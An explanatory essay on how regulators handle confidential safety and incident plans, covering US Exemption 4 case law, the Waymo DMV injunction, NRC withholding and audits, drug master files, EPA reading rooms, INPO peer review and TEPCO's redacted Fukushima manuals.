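The Department of Justice's October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, told agencies to stop applying the competitive harm test. It also said that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency tells it before submission that the information will become public, and courts have since agreed. A regulator that wants to remain free to publish incident plans can therefore state on the filing form that it will publish them. Promising secrecy would strengthen the company's case.

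The guidance also discusses an earlier Supreme Court case on confidential informants, in which the Court held that people can speak in confidence even if they know a few others will hear what they said. On that reasoning, a company can still call its incident plan confidential after sharing it with the fire brigade, but not after posting it on its website.

### The harm rule of 2016

The argument over harm continued after Argus Leader because Congress had amended the act in 2016. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment did not apply in Argus Leader because the newspaper had made its request years earlier.

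Courts then had to decide what interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019, a federal court in northern California held that it protects privacy itself. Publication always destroys privacy, so on this view the 2016 rule adds almost nothing. A federal court in Washington disagreed the same year, requiring agencies to explain how release would cause genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests and so discourage others from giving the government similar information.

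The first appeals court to rule on the question sided largely with Washington. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist had sought records of the Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval of a drug for a neuromuscular disease. The Second Circuit held that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests, so an agency has to show foreseeable harm to those interests. A lawyer for the journalist's side, quoted in SMU's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning*, said the court had rejected the idea that confidentiality was "all we need to show". The journalist still lost. According to Justia's summary of the case, the agencies had produced more than 45,000 pages, some of them redacted, and the court upheld the redactions.

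The Second Circuit's rule in Seife revives part of the National Parks test but is easier for a company to meet. National Parks required substantial harm to a company's competitive position, while Seife requires only foreseeable harm to its commercial or financial interests. The judge in the Washington case acknowledged that the 2016 rule replaces the old test "to some extent".

Agencies still win under the combined test. In August 2026 a district court let the Department of Agriculture withhold parts of documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a climate-friendly beef label. According to LAW.co's case summary, *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), the court found both that the exemption applied and that disclosure would foreseeably cause competitive harm.

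An older criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, could make the 2016 harm rule irrelevant. The Act forbids federal officials to disclose a wide range of business information unless the law authorises them to, and the 2016 rule does not require officials to show harm where another law prohibits release. Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. If that is still true, officials would never have to show harm to withhold commercial information under that exemption. But Argus Leader widened the exemption, perhaps beyond what the Act covers, and the Department of Justice's guide, which mainly covers decisions up to the end of 2022, treats the relationship between the two as unsettled.

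### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a company may argue that publishing its secrets is such a taking. The Supreme Court considered this argument in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto in 1984. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data when considering another's application and disclose much of the safety data to the public.

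The Court held that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosure took that property depended mainly on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data. The Court divided Monsanto's submissions into three periods. Before October 1972, the pesticide law didn't guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets, and breaking that promise could be a taking. After that date, Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products, so disclosure under those terms was not a taking.

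Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto could not use the Constitution to block a lawful disclosure. It could only claim compensation afterwards. The Court added in a footnote that if published data reveal harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the lost sales do not count as the taking of a trade secret, because the law protects a company's lead over its competitors.

The decision means that a legislature has much more freedom to publish safety procedures if it announces publication before companies file them than if it promises secrecy and then changes its mind. Advance notice does not always save a disclosure law, though. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to publication of the ingredients in each brand of cigarettes, even though the manufacturers knew the terms. The reason given in the lead opinion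 was that the state had offered them nothing of comparable value in return.

### Lawsuits to stop a release

A company can sue an agency to stop it from releasing records. This is called a "reverse" case because in most public records cases, a requester sues an agency for refusing to release something. In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot bring a federal reverse case under the Freedom of Information Act itself, because the act's exemptions allow an agency to withhold documents but do not require it to. The company can instead ask a court to review the agency's decision on the ground that release would break another law, usually the Trade Secrets Act. One such case, which General Electric brought against the NRC over an internal report on its reactors, reached a federal appeals court in 1984.

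Agencies normally warn a company before they release its documents, which gives the company time to object or sue. The requester may not be a party to the lawsuit, and if the agency loses interest in the case, the judge hears only from the company.

One example is a 2022 California case about how driverless taxis handle emergencies. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had applied in early 2021 for a permit to deploy its cars on public roads. State rules require the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve an application before a company can deploy, so the DMV read the full text. Waymo marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential business information.

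Waymo's application included parts of both a safety procedure and an incident plan. Techwire's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times article, reports that Waymo wanted to withhold how it would handle an emergency and what it would do if a car drove somewhere it should not. It also wanted to withhold descriptions of crashes and the car's limits in San Francisco's tunnels, on tight curves and on steep hills. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) adds that the disputed material covered the company's internal process for assessing and correcting the circumstances that led to collisions.

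The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) gives the sequence of events. On about 18 October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that somebody had requested the company's application under California's public records law. The DMV asked Waymo for a redacted version and sent it to the requester, who was never publicly identified. Engadget's *Waymo sues to keep autonomous vehicle emergency protocols secret* reported that some of the redactions covered the DMV's own questions. On 3 January 2022, the DMV told Waymo that the requester had challenged some of the redactions. Waymo agreed on 20 January to release some of the text but kept the rest hidden. The DMV said it would release the unredacted application unless a court ordered it not to, and Waymo sued the next day.

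Waymo argued that disclosure would let competitors learn how it had solved difficult engineering and business problems. Kennedy, writing for a law journal's blog, lists the steps Waymo said it had taken to protect the information, including limits on staff access, confidentiality agreements, and physical and software barriers. The company also warned that other firms would hesitate to invest in California if the state released their secrets. It said it had already published almost everything in the application, and that the redactions hid technical details of how it achieved its safety record. It had published data on 6.1 million miles of test driving in Arizona, including 18 crashes and 29 near misses, though a fire crew could not learn from those figures what the car would do in the next crash.

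The judge, Shelleyanne Chang, temporarily blocked the release on 31 January. She then had to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the court can hear the full case. That decision depends on how likely the company is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. California courts are reluctant to stop a state agency from doing its job, so Waymo also had to make a significant showing of irreparable injury.

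Its chance of winning depended on section 1060 of California's Evidence Code, which lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, and prevent others from disclosing it, as long as secrecy will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The state's public records law exempts documents that this privilege protects. Unlike the federal tests, section 1060 covers the effect of secrecy on other people as well as the owner's interests. Somebody could have argued that hiding how a driverless car behaves in an emergency is unjust to the people who share the road with it.

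Nobody made this argument or any other for disclosure. On 14 February the DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose the injunction. The requester never appeared in the case, and the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described that absence as apparently a key factor in the outcome. The judge relied on Waymo's sworn statements and noted that she had no evidence of fraud or injustice. Neither the DMV nor the requester had claimed that delay would harm them, so she had no evidence of that either. She called Waymo's likelihood of success "very high" and granted the injunction on 22 February.

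The ruling establishes less than the headlines suggested. The judge did not decide after a contested hearing that a driverless-car company's emergency procedures are trade secrets, and nothing in the ruling indicates that she read the hidden passages. The law firm O'Hagan Meyer's note on the case, *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*, points out that a court could still have ordered disclosure after further proceedings. Press coverage stops at the injunction, and it is unclear how the case ended.

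The DMV had the unredacted text and the technical knowledge to say which redactions were excessive. But it told Waymo to sue and then declined to oppose the suit, which left the decision to a judge who had heard only one side. A regulator may have good reasons to do this, such as the cost of litigation or the risk of liability for releasing a real secret. When it does, the requester has to hire a lawyer and argue about passages that only the other parties have seen.

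### One passage under different tests

The frozen-pea factory shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that a regulator holds its incident plan, and that the plan contains this invented passage:

> If ammonia in the freezer hall passes 300 parts per million, the supervisor stops the quick-freeze cycle (minus 41 degrees, nine minutes) and closes valves 6 and 11 by hand. At night only one supervisor and one guard are on site, so the east gate stays unlocked for the fire brigade. In last spring's drill, closing both valves took fourteen minutes against a target of five.

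The table shows the likely results, assuming that the factory keeps the plan private, the regulator has promised to do the same, and a court would accept the passage as commercial information.

| Part of the passage | National Parks | Critical Mass or Argus Leader alone | Argus Leader with the harm rule, as in Seife | California's section 1060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing temperature and time | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
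| Which valves to close | Public | Secret | Probably public | Probably public |
| Night staffing and the unlocked gate | Public | Secret | Probably public | Probably public |
| The slow drill | Public | Secret | Open to argument | Probably public |

The freezing cycle is secret under every test because a rival could copy it. It may even meet the narrow federal definition of a trade secret. The regulator must separate secret from non-secret text, so it can black out the figures in brackets but must still consider the rest of the passage.

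The plan's sentence about which valves to close would not help a rival sell peas, so it fails any test that requires competitive harm. Under Argus Leader alone, the factory's habit of keeping the plan private is enough to protect it. The northern California court's reading of the harm rule also protects it, because the court counts the loss of privacy as the harm.

Publishing the fact that a food factory leaves a gate unlocked for the fire brigade would create a security risk, not a commercial one. To withhold that detail under the tests for commercial information, the regulator would have to present the risk as commercial. A security category would fit better, but an ordinary food factory may fall outside all of them. The factory could also solve the problem by locking the gate and giving the fire brigade a key.

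The slow drill causes the most difficulty. A supermarket that reads about it might cancel its contract, and the factory could call that foreseeable financial harm under Seife. National Parks would not have protected the drill result, because the loss would come from the factory's poor performance rather than a rival's use of its secrets. The Monsanto footnote draws a similar line, although that case concerned property rather than public records. In California, the factory would first have to persuade a court that a bad drill result is a trade secret. If the factory had also told the town that it could close the valves in five minutes, a requester could argue that secrecy was concealing a fraud, but only if the requester already suspected what had been redacted.

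## How confidential review is carried out

In a confidential review, a regulator or another reviewer examines a company's documents but is not allowed to publish them. The regulator sometimes has to let other people read the parts it has agreed to keep secret. Industries carry out these reviews in different ways, and the differences matter most when something later goes wrong and an outsider wants to know what the reviewer saw.

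### Two versions of one report

Companies that want the NRC to review a reactor design file many of their reports twice, once in full and once with deletions for the public. The rule that governs this is 10 CFR 2.390, and eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* gives its text as of July 2026. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company marks every page that contains a secret and states the reason, such as "trade secret". If it forgets, the NRC may publish the page and has no duty to check it for secrets first.
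2. A senior manager who has reviewed the material signs an affidavit, a sworn statement that must show where the secrets are in the document, why the rule allows the NRC to withhold them, and what harm would follow from publication.
3. The NRC decides whether the material is confidential. It considers whether the owner has kept it secret, whether the owner customarily does so with such material, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether public sources already contain it.
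4. If the material is confidential, the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the agency's decision. Under the rule, it could decide to publish even a real trade secret.
5. If the NRC refuses to keep the material secret, it gives the company its reasons and sets a date for publication.

A company can ask the NRC to return a document it has filed. The NRC keeps the document if it formed part of the basis for a decision or if somebody has already requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

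Until November 2025, the NRC also considered at the third step whether publication was likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. This was the main criterion in the National Parks test, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reports that the agency removed a provision on confidential information that month, along with other rules it considered duplicative or inconsistent with statute. Companies must still describe the harm in the affidavit, and the NRC needs that description for the weighing at the fourth step.

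Outsiders have no formal role in these steps. Anyone who wants to read a deleted passage has to file a public records request or take part in a licensing hearing.

### From filing to safety evaluation

The company TerraPower is developing Natrium, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In March 2024 it sent the NRC a topical report, a document about one technical subject. The NRC reviews each topical report once so that later licence applications can refer to it. This one covered how to analyse accidents that might release radioactive material, such as a dropped fuel assembly or a sodium leak. TerraPower enclosed an affidavit, a public version and a full version (TerraPower, 2024).

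The covering letter to NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Topical Report NAT-9394* (2025) gives the dates of the next steps. After a month the staff decided the report had enough information for a detailed review. From July 2024 to January 2025 they audited supporting material that TerraPower had not filed. In February 2025 the company submitted a revised report that answered questions from the audit, again in two versions and with a new affidavit. The NRC dealt with the secrecy claim separately in its *Request for Withholding Proprietary Information from Public Disclosure* (2025), released at the end of April. It issued its evaluation on 19 August, nearly 17 months after the first filing.

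The affidavit is much less specific than the rule might suggest. In TerraPower (2025), a senior vice president declared under penalty of perjury that the full version contained information the company held in confidence. He did not justify each deletion separately, and he described the harm in a single sentence. He wrote that competitors could offer similar products at less expense by using similar methods, equipment, testing, contractors or licensing approaches. That sentence could apply to almost any engineering document. The NRC evidently accepted the claim, because its own evaluation has deletions in the same style.

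In the public version of the report, double square brackets mark each deletion, and a label shows whether the reason is commercial secrecy, export control or both. Readers can therefore see how much is missing and the stated reason, but not whether that reason is justified.

The NRC published a 19-page evaluation with some passages deleted. Readers can usually tell what the staff examined and concluded, but not always why. For example, the staff found the method for analysing fuel loaded into the wrong position acceptable "because", and the rest of the reason is blank. One pair of brackets still contains its text, perhaps by mistake. It shows only that a figure for leaks can come from either of two computer codes or from a manual calculation. That information is not very sensitive, but one phrase is not enough to judge the other deletions.

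An opponent of the reactor can learn more from the public version about what the NRC left open than about what persuaded it. The staff attached seven conditions to the approval, and nearly all the text of those conditions is public. The staff had not decided whether the calculations were cautious enough, because that would require comparing them with experiments. They found the detailed method for dropped fuel too undeveloped for licensing, and noted that TerraPower had not yet developed one for working out leak rates. They did not judge whether the reactor design itself was acceptable.

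In September 2025, TerraPower (2025) filed the approved report, which included the NRC's letter and evaluation. It again filed a public version and a withheld version, and the affidavit repeated the sentence about harm word for word.

The NRC reviews parts of emergency planning in the same way. It has audited TerraPower's method for sizing the emergency planning zone around a Natrium reactor. In June 2026 it released its *Completeness Determination* (2026) for a report on emergency action levels, the plant conditions operators use to decide which class of emergency to declare.

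### Letting opponents read the secret version

In the Waymo case, the requester could not see the passages in dispute. Judges can solve this problem with a protective order, which lets one side in a case read the other's secrets on condition that it does not pass them on.

Under the NRC's rule, as published in the eCFR, people "properly and directly concerned" keep whatever right they have to inspect a document that is withheld from the public. The NRC can order a company to let the parties to a hearing read the withheld version under a protective order, and to let contractors and officials from other government bodies read it under a protective agreement. These readers, including the company's opponents in a hearing, can get access while the NRC is still deciding whether to withhold the document from the public.

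Typically, the opponent names the lawyers and experts who need access, and each signs a promise to keep the document secret. They read the full document and file any argument that discusses it under seal. If the confidential information comes up at the hearing, the judges close the session to the public. If the NRC later decides that the information should be public, it must also release the transcript of the closed session.

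To join a hearing, opponents must first identify a specific fault in the application, which is hard when the relevant information has been withheld. NRC hearing notices have therefore commonly allowed potential parties to request sensitive documents early if they can show that they are likely to qualify for the hearing and need the information. These requests are usually due within ten days of the notice, which leaves little time for a residents' group that still has to find a nuclear engineer.

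In March 2026 the NRC proposed to complete contested hearings generally within 8 to 14 months, with strict deadlines. Experts would then have even less time to study withheld calculations, though the rules on access might stay the same.

A protective order gives an opponent the best chance to test a company's claims, because a qualified critic reads the same pages as the regulator and can demand an answer from the company. But a critic who finds a serious fault can tell the judges but not the people who live near the plant. The public has to assess the result from what the judges can write without revealing confidential information.

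### Medicines whose makers cannot see the recipe

A pharmaceutical company seeking a regulator's approval for a tablet often buys the active ingredient from a supplier, which may keep the manufacturing method secret from its customer.

In the United States, the supplier can, but does not have to, send the details directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a drug master file, under 21 CFR 314.420. The supplier then gives the FDA a letter authorising it to consult the file for a particular customer, and the customer includes a copy of the letter in its own application. The FDA reads the file when it reviews an application that depends on it, but does not approve the file. If the reviewers find a deficiency, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that the deficiency exists and what general subject it concerns.

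The European system gives the customer more information. The supplier divides its active substance master file into an applicant's part, which the customer can read, and a restricted part. The applicant's part outlines how the supplier makes the ingredient and covers its impurities and quality tests, so that the customer knows enough to take legal responsibility for the finished medicine. The restricted part contains the detailed manufacturing steps and the evidence that they work reliably. Regulators read both parts and send questions about the restricted part only to the supplier.

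Both systems rely on the regulator to notice problems that the customer cannot see. In 2018 authorities in Europe and the United States began recalling valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, after NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, turned up in the active ingredient from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai. The contamination came from a change the manufacturer had made to its process years earlier. The FDA said in 2019 that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how the process could form NDMA. Tablet makers might have missed the risk even with the full recipe, but dividing the information left fewer chemists in a position to ask about it.

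A customer who distrusts the file can inspect the supplier's factory, if their contract allows it, or buy elsewhere. Patients and independent researchers can make a public records request, but a manufacturing process is the clearest example of a trade secret, even under the narrow federal definition.

### Supervised reading rooms

American plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These include accident scenarios, with estimates of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s the EPA considered putting the scenarios on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets, while environmental groups wanted people to know about the hazards near their homes.

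Congress settled the dispute in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act exempted the scenarios from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulations the following year created at least 50 federal reading rooms across the country. A visitor shows photo identification, signs in and reads a paper copy under supervision. Each month, a visitor can read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. Visitors may take notes but may not photocopy or photograph the pages. Officials who release the scenarios without authority can be fined, but a company may publish its own.

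This method lets anyone read the information but makes it inconvenient to collect in bulk. A resident can spend an afternoon reading about the chlorine plant across the river, but a journalist would need almost a century to compare all of the nearly 12,000 plants in the programme at ten a month. The law separately allows qualified researchers to obtain the scenarios, but they may not pass on the information in a form that identifies the plants.

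The 1999 law restricts access only to the accident scenarios, and since 2024 the dispute has been over how easily people can get the rest of each plan. In March 2024 the EPA issued a rule that requires a plant to give certain safety information, on request, to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. The agency also launched an online tool for searching the unrestricted parts of the plans. After the change of government, it announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and it took the tool offline the following month. People who had relied on the tool had to go back to using reading rooms and formal requests to get the same information.

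### Reading a document and leaving it behind

During its audit of TerraPower's supporting material, the NRC read documents that stayed with the company. NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an instruction to staff who review reactors, sets out the procedure for such audits. The audit team writes a plan and a list of the documents it wants, and publishes the plan with any confidential information removed. Staff then read calculations, procedures and computer manuals at the company's offices or through an online portal, and question the engineers who use them.

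The NRC tells the company to set up the portal so that staff cannot download, copy or store anything, and says this is to prevent the files from becoming official agency records. In a 2026 audit plan, the NRC again told TerraPower that it might ask to see material in an "electronic reading room". Only the regulator can use this room, unlike the EPA's reading rooms.

A company is likely to show reviewers more if they take nothing away, and NRC staff can look through many files without waiting for formal submissions. As a safeguard, the company must formally file any information that the NRC will rely on for a regulatory finding, with confidential passages withheld from the public as usual. After the audit, the team writes a summary that names the participants and lists the documents they read in enough detail for someone to find them again in the company's system. The summary must not contain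 final conclusions, because the NRC cannot base a licensing decision on an audit alone.

It can be hard to tell whether reviewers read a document for background or relied on it. In the TerraPower evaluation, the NRC staff reported that they had audited the company's calculations for misloaded fuel and found them consistent with the report. They also looked at technical manuals for the software that models dropped fuel, which "appeared to be suitable". Unless TerraPower also filed those documents, a later investigator can learn their titles but has to ask the company for the contents.

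The audit summary can be slow to appear. The guidance calls for it within 90 days of the end of the audit, or before the decision it supports if that comes sooner. The TerraPower summary, NRC's *Summary Report On The Regulatory Audit Of Topical Report, TP-LIC-RPT-0007* (2025), is dated 6 June 2025, 128 days after the audit ended. The agency released it a month later, still before the safety evaluation.

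The NRC's *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026) sets out similar rules for inspectors at working plants. They have a right to see documents about regulated activities on much the same terms as the plant's own employees. An inspector can read a file on the company's network without putting it in the NRC's possession, but if the inspector prints it, photocopies it or copies it out by hand, the NRC possesses the copy and people can request it. A company that considers the copy secret has until ten working days after the inspection's final meeting to supply an affidavit.

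The manual also explains which draft documents inspectors should keep. For example, an inspector who compares a draft wiring drawing with the work in progress can discard the drawing if nothing is wrong, but should keep it if it shows that the wiring breaks the rules on keeping electrical systems apart, because the company may not be able to produce the draft later. Inspectors generally discard their notes once the report is final.

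This is sensible, but it leaves more evidence for criticisms than for clean results, which are likely to matter most to investigators after an accident. They can find out that an inspector looked at a procedure in May and raised no concern, but may then discover that the company has since rewritten it twice. A good list of documents at least shows whether anybody opened the file. With BP's spill plan, critics could only infer that nobody had read it properly because it listed walruses among the wildlife in the Gulf of Mexico.

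### Confidential peer review in nuclear power

The NRC tells its inspectors that they should generally not copy confidential commercial information, such as third-party accreditation reports, unless they need it for their work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body whose safety reports were at issue in the Critical Mass case, accredits training programmes at American nuclear plants. It also runs the best-known system of confidential peer review in any dangerous industry.

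The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded in 1979, and every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch control-room crews and maintenance workers, interview managers, and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. INPO then sends the company a confidential report and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company must respond with a plan to correct the problems.

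*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how the ratings influence executives. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's results by name. The head of a poorly rated company had to sit among people who understood that a bad accident at his plant could shut down theirs. The ratings also affect costs, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, considers them when it sets premiums.

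Rees thought this pressure had made plants safer, but his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows its limits. INPO had privately pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years to run the plant better, with little success. In 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the reactors to shut down. INPO then sent the company a severe criticism of its management, and its two most senior executives left in 1988. The company did not change its leadership until a regulator with legal powers had publicly closed the plant.

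American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and sudden automatic shutdowns became much rarer. These figures are encouraging because steady running suggests good maintenance, but they do not directly measure the chance of a severe accident. It is also difficult to tell how much peer review contributed, since the NRC tightened its requirements and operators gained experience over the same period. Because every company joined INPO, researchers cannot compare reviewed plants with similar plants that had no peer review.

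Peer reviewers can also miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years while both INPO and the NRC were reviewing the plant.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended a body like INPO for offshore oil, but recognised that conditions there were different. Nuclear companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO and had little to lose by showing one another their mistakes, whereas oil companies compete for the same fields and guard their technology.

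Outsiders do not normally see INPO ratings, so they cannot challenge them. Staff at the NRC, which has legal powers, can read the reports, but if INPO and the NRC both miss an error, no one else is likely to find it. The table compares this arrangement with the other five.

| Method | Completeness of access | Record left behind | Room for challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired documents | The regulator reads everything the company files, and the public reads a version with deletions | Both versions and the evaluation stay in the agency's files | The regulator can reject a secrecy claim, and outsiders can make a records request or join a hearing |
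| Protective order | Opponents and their experts read the withheld pages they need for the case | Sealed filings and transcripts, which may become public later | Strong inside the hearing, but the experts cannot tell the public what they read |
| Drug master file | The regulator reads the whole file, and the applicant reads little in the US and the open part in Europe | The regulator keeps the file | Weak, because the applicant does not learn the details of a fault in the secret part |
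| Supervised reading room | Anyone can read a complete accident scenario, for a limited number of plants | The EPA keeps the scenario, and the visitor keeps handwritten notes | A resident can question the scenario but has no copy to show anyone |
| Inspection at the company's premises | Potentially everything relevant, though staff often read only a sample | A summary or report, with the documents behind any finding | Weak, because outsiders must get the other documents from the company |
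| INPO peer review | Very wide, including observation of staff at work | A confidential report that the NRC can read | None for the public, though other companies and the insurer can apply pressure |

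## Why incident plans are harder to keep secret than other procedures

The frozen-pea factory's freezing temperature is useful even if only the staff know it. Its incident plan is different, because it expects a fire crew to arrive at the right gate and a school across the road to shut its windows. This difference supports an argument for sharing incident plans that does not apply to most of a safety procedure:

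1. An incident plan works only if people outside the company act on it.
2. They cannot act on instructions they have never read or practised.
3. Keeping the plan secret from them therefore defeats it.

A factory owner who cares only about saving the factory has reason to accept the argument, because it doesn't rely on a public right to know or on suspicion of the company.

### How far the argument reaches

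Some incident plans do not depend on outsiders, such as the manual that reactor operators follow in their control room or a software firm's instructions for restoring a lost database. Even the pea factory's plan is partly internal, because the supervisor closes the valves without help from the fire brigade. There may be other reasons to show these internal procedures to somebody.

People can sometimes follow an incident plan they have not read. Airline passengers who have never seen the crew's manual still go down the slide when the crew shout at them to jump. A neighbour of a pea factory needs to know that the siren means "go indoors and close the windows", but doesn't need the valve numbers. Reading a plan may not be enough either, which is why nuclear regulators make plants and counties rehearse.

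People need some information before an emergency if there will be no time to explain it during one. On the night of the Bhopal gas leak, doctors treated thousands of patients without reliable information about which gas had poisoned them. The U.S. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which set up local committees to write emergency plans for chemical accidents and opened those plans to the public. Companies must give the committees the information they need for planning.

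Some details of an incident plan should be kept from the general public because they can help an attacker. A bomber who knows where staff assemble after an alarm can leave a second bomb there, and a hacker who knows what triggers an alert can avoid setting it off. The fire brigade can still be given such details, but a document kept in forty fire stations will probably leak sooner or later, so the company should give crews only what they need for their own work.

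The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that each outsider should have the part of the plan they will have to act on. It does not settle who should read the internal parts, which was the issue in Japan in 2011.

### The blacked-out manuals from Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. That summer the chairman of a lower-house committee in the Diet, Japan's parliament, asked the responsible minister for the manuals that the operators were supposed to have followed, and on 30 August the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) asked TEPCO to submit them, according to NISA's *Seismic Damage Information (the 244th Release)* (2011). NISA, the nuclear regulator, was part of the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

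In early September TEPCO gave the committee 12 pages, almost entirely blacked out. NISA contributed to the redactions by formally asking TEPCO to pay close attention to physical protection (protecting nuclear plants against theft and sabotage), according to a Kyodo News report summarised in the blog post *TEPCO's Extreme Blackout* (2011). On 12 September TEPCO submitted the cover and table of contents of its severe accident manual for Unit 1. Another post, *TEPCO Did It Again* (2011), relays an Asahi Shimbun report that TEPCO had blacked out 48 of the 50 lines, leaving only "fire extinguishing line" and "inert gas" legible.

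Four days later the head of NISA, Hiroyuki Fukano, criticised TEPCO in an interview with the Mainichi newspaper for withholding information, although NISA had encouraged the redactions. He said his agency had still not received the full manual (*Nuclear watchdog criticizes TEPCO over blacked-out documents*, 2011).

NISA then used its legal powers, ordering TEPCO on 26 September to hand over the accident manuals for Units 1 to 3. TEPCO did so within two days, as it confirmed in *Receipt of additional instruction documents from Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency* (2011). NISA also told the company to list the passages that could harm safety if they became public, according to TEPCO's *Report on the Accident Operation Manuals of Units 1 to 3* (2011). TEPCO delivered its list for Unit 1 on 3 October and got three extra days for Units 2 and 3. On 14 October NISA ordered it to explain how far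 the operators had followed the manuals. The company sent its answer for Unit 1 a week later, as it announced in *Report on application status of the Accident Operation Manuals of Unit 1* (2011).

NISA published parts of the Unit 1 manuals on 24 October. They included the 12 pages from September, this time without redactions. The only text NISA removed from the published chapters was personal information in the lists of revisions. Kyodo News' *TEPCO accident operation manuals with, without blackouts* (2011) shows the two versions of one page side by side.

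Both sides explained themselves at a press conference that evening, according to the transcript from 政府・東京電力統合対策室 (2011), the joint response office of the government and TEPCO. The company's spokesman, Matsumoto, said the manuals were internal documents and therefore confidential in principle. He said they contained intellectual property, including the results of joint research with reactor manufacturers and other power companies, and that terrorists who read them would know in advance how the operators would respond to an attack. When a reporter asked for examples, he mentioned the names of the panels that held particular switches and the instrument readings on which operators based their decisions.

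Matsumoto also defended the extent of the redactions. He said the committee had asked about two technical points, including whether operators had to limit how fast a cooling system lowered the reactor's temperature. TEPCO had left the answers legible and covered the rest. This may accurately describe the request, but it doesn't explain why the rest had to be secret.

NISA's officials said that Japan's reactor law defines what must stay secret for physical protection, and that they had found no such information in the published chapters. They accepted that the manuals might contain TEPCO's intellectual property, but decided that finding the cause of such a serious accident mattered more. Matsumoto called this a difference of opinion about safety and said TEPCO had not changed its position.

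Physical protection, one of the two reasons for the redactions, could have justified blacking out some text, but NISA found none that qualified. The other reason was intellectual property. TEPCO said the text contained some, but the public interest outweighed it. The committee couldn't have tested either claim in September, because it had only the redacted version.

The remaining chapters took longer to publish. NISA's *Regarding the Notification of Disclosure of the Emergency Operating Procedures* (2011) dealt with Units 2 and 3 in early November, and TEPCO sent another list of sensitive passages on 14 November. On 8 December, the ministry, METI (2011), issued a notice about publishing the manuals for all three reactors.

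### What the manuals assumed about electricity

Large pumps in a nuclear plant run on alternating current (AC) from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators. Many instruments, control panels and valves can run on direct current (DC) from batteries. TEPCO's manual for Unit 1 had a procedure for losing all AC power. It assumed that the batteries would still work, and that the grid or a diesel generator would be back within ten hours, about as long as the batteries could last.

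The tsunami flooded the diesel generators, and at Unit 1 it also disabled the batteries and the switchboards that distributed their power. In the transcript, Matsumoto explained that TEPCO had not planned for this because its engineers thought diesel generators might fail, since they have moving parts, but considered batteries and switchboards more reliable because they don't. That reasoning works for mechanical breakdowns but not for a flood, which can ruin both kinds of equipment at once. The manual had instructions for the loss of a DC switchboard, but these assumed that the other switchboard still worked.

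The government's inquiry, in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, found that before the tsunami, staff at the plant and at head office believed they could shut the reactors down safely as long as they followed the prescribed procedures. After the power failed, the operators of Unit 1 could no longer see whether the valves were open on the isolation condenser, the system that should have cooled the reactor without pumps. The inquiry found that the valves had closed automatically when the control power failed, and that nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. The operators tried to work it three times that evening, and TEPCO later told NISA that no written procedure applied to any of those attempts.

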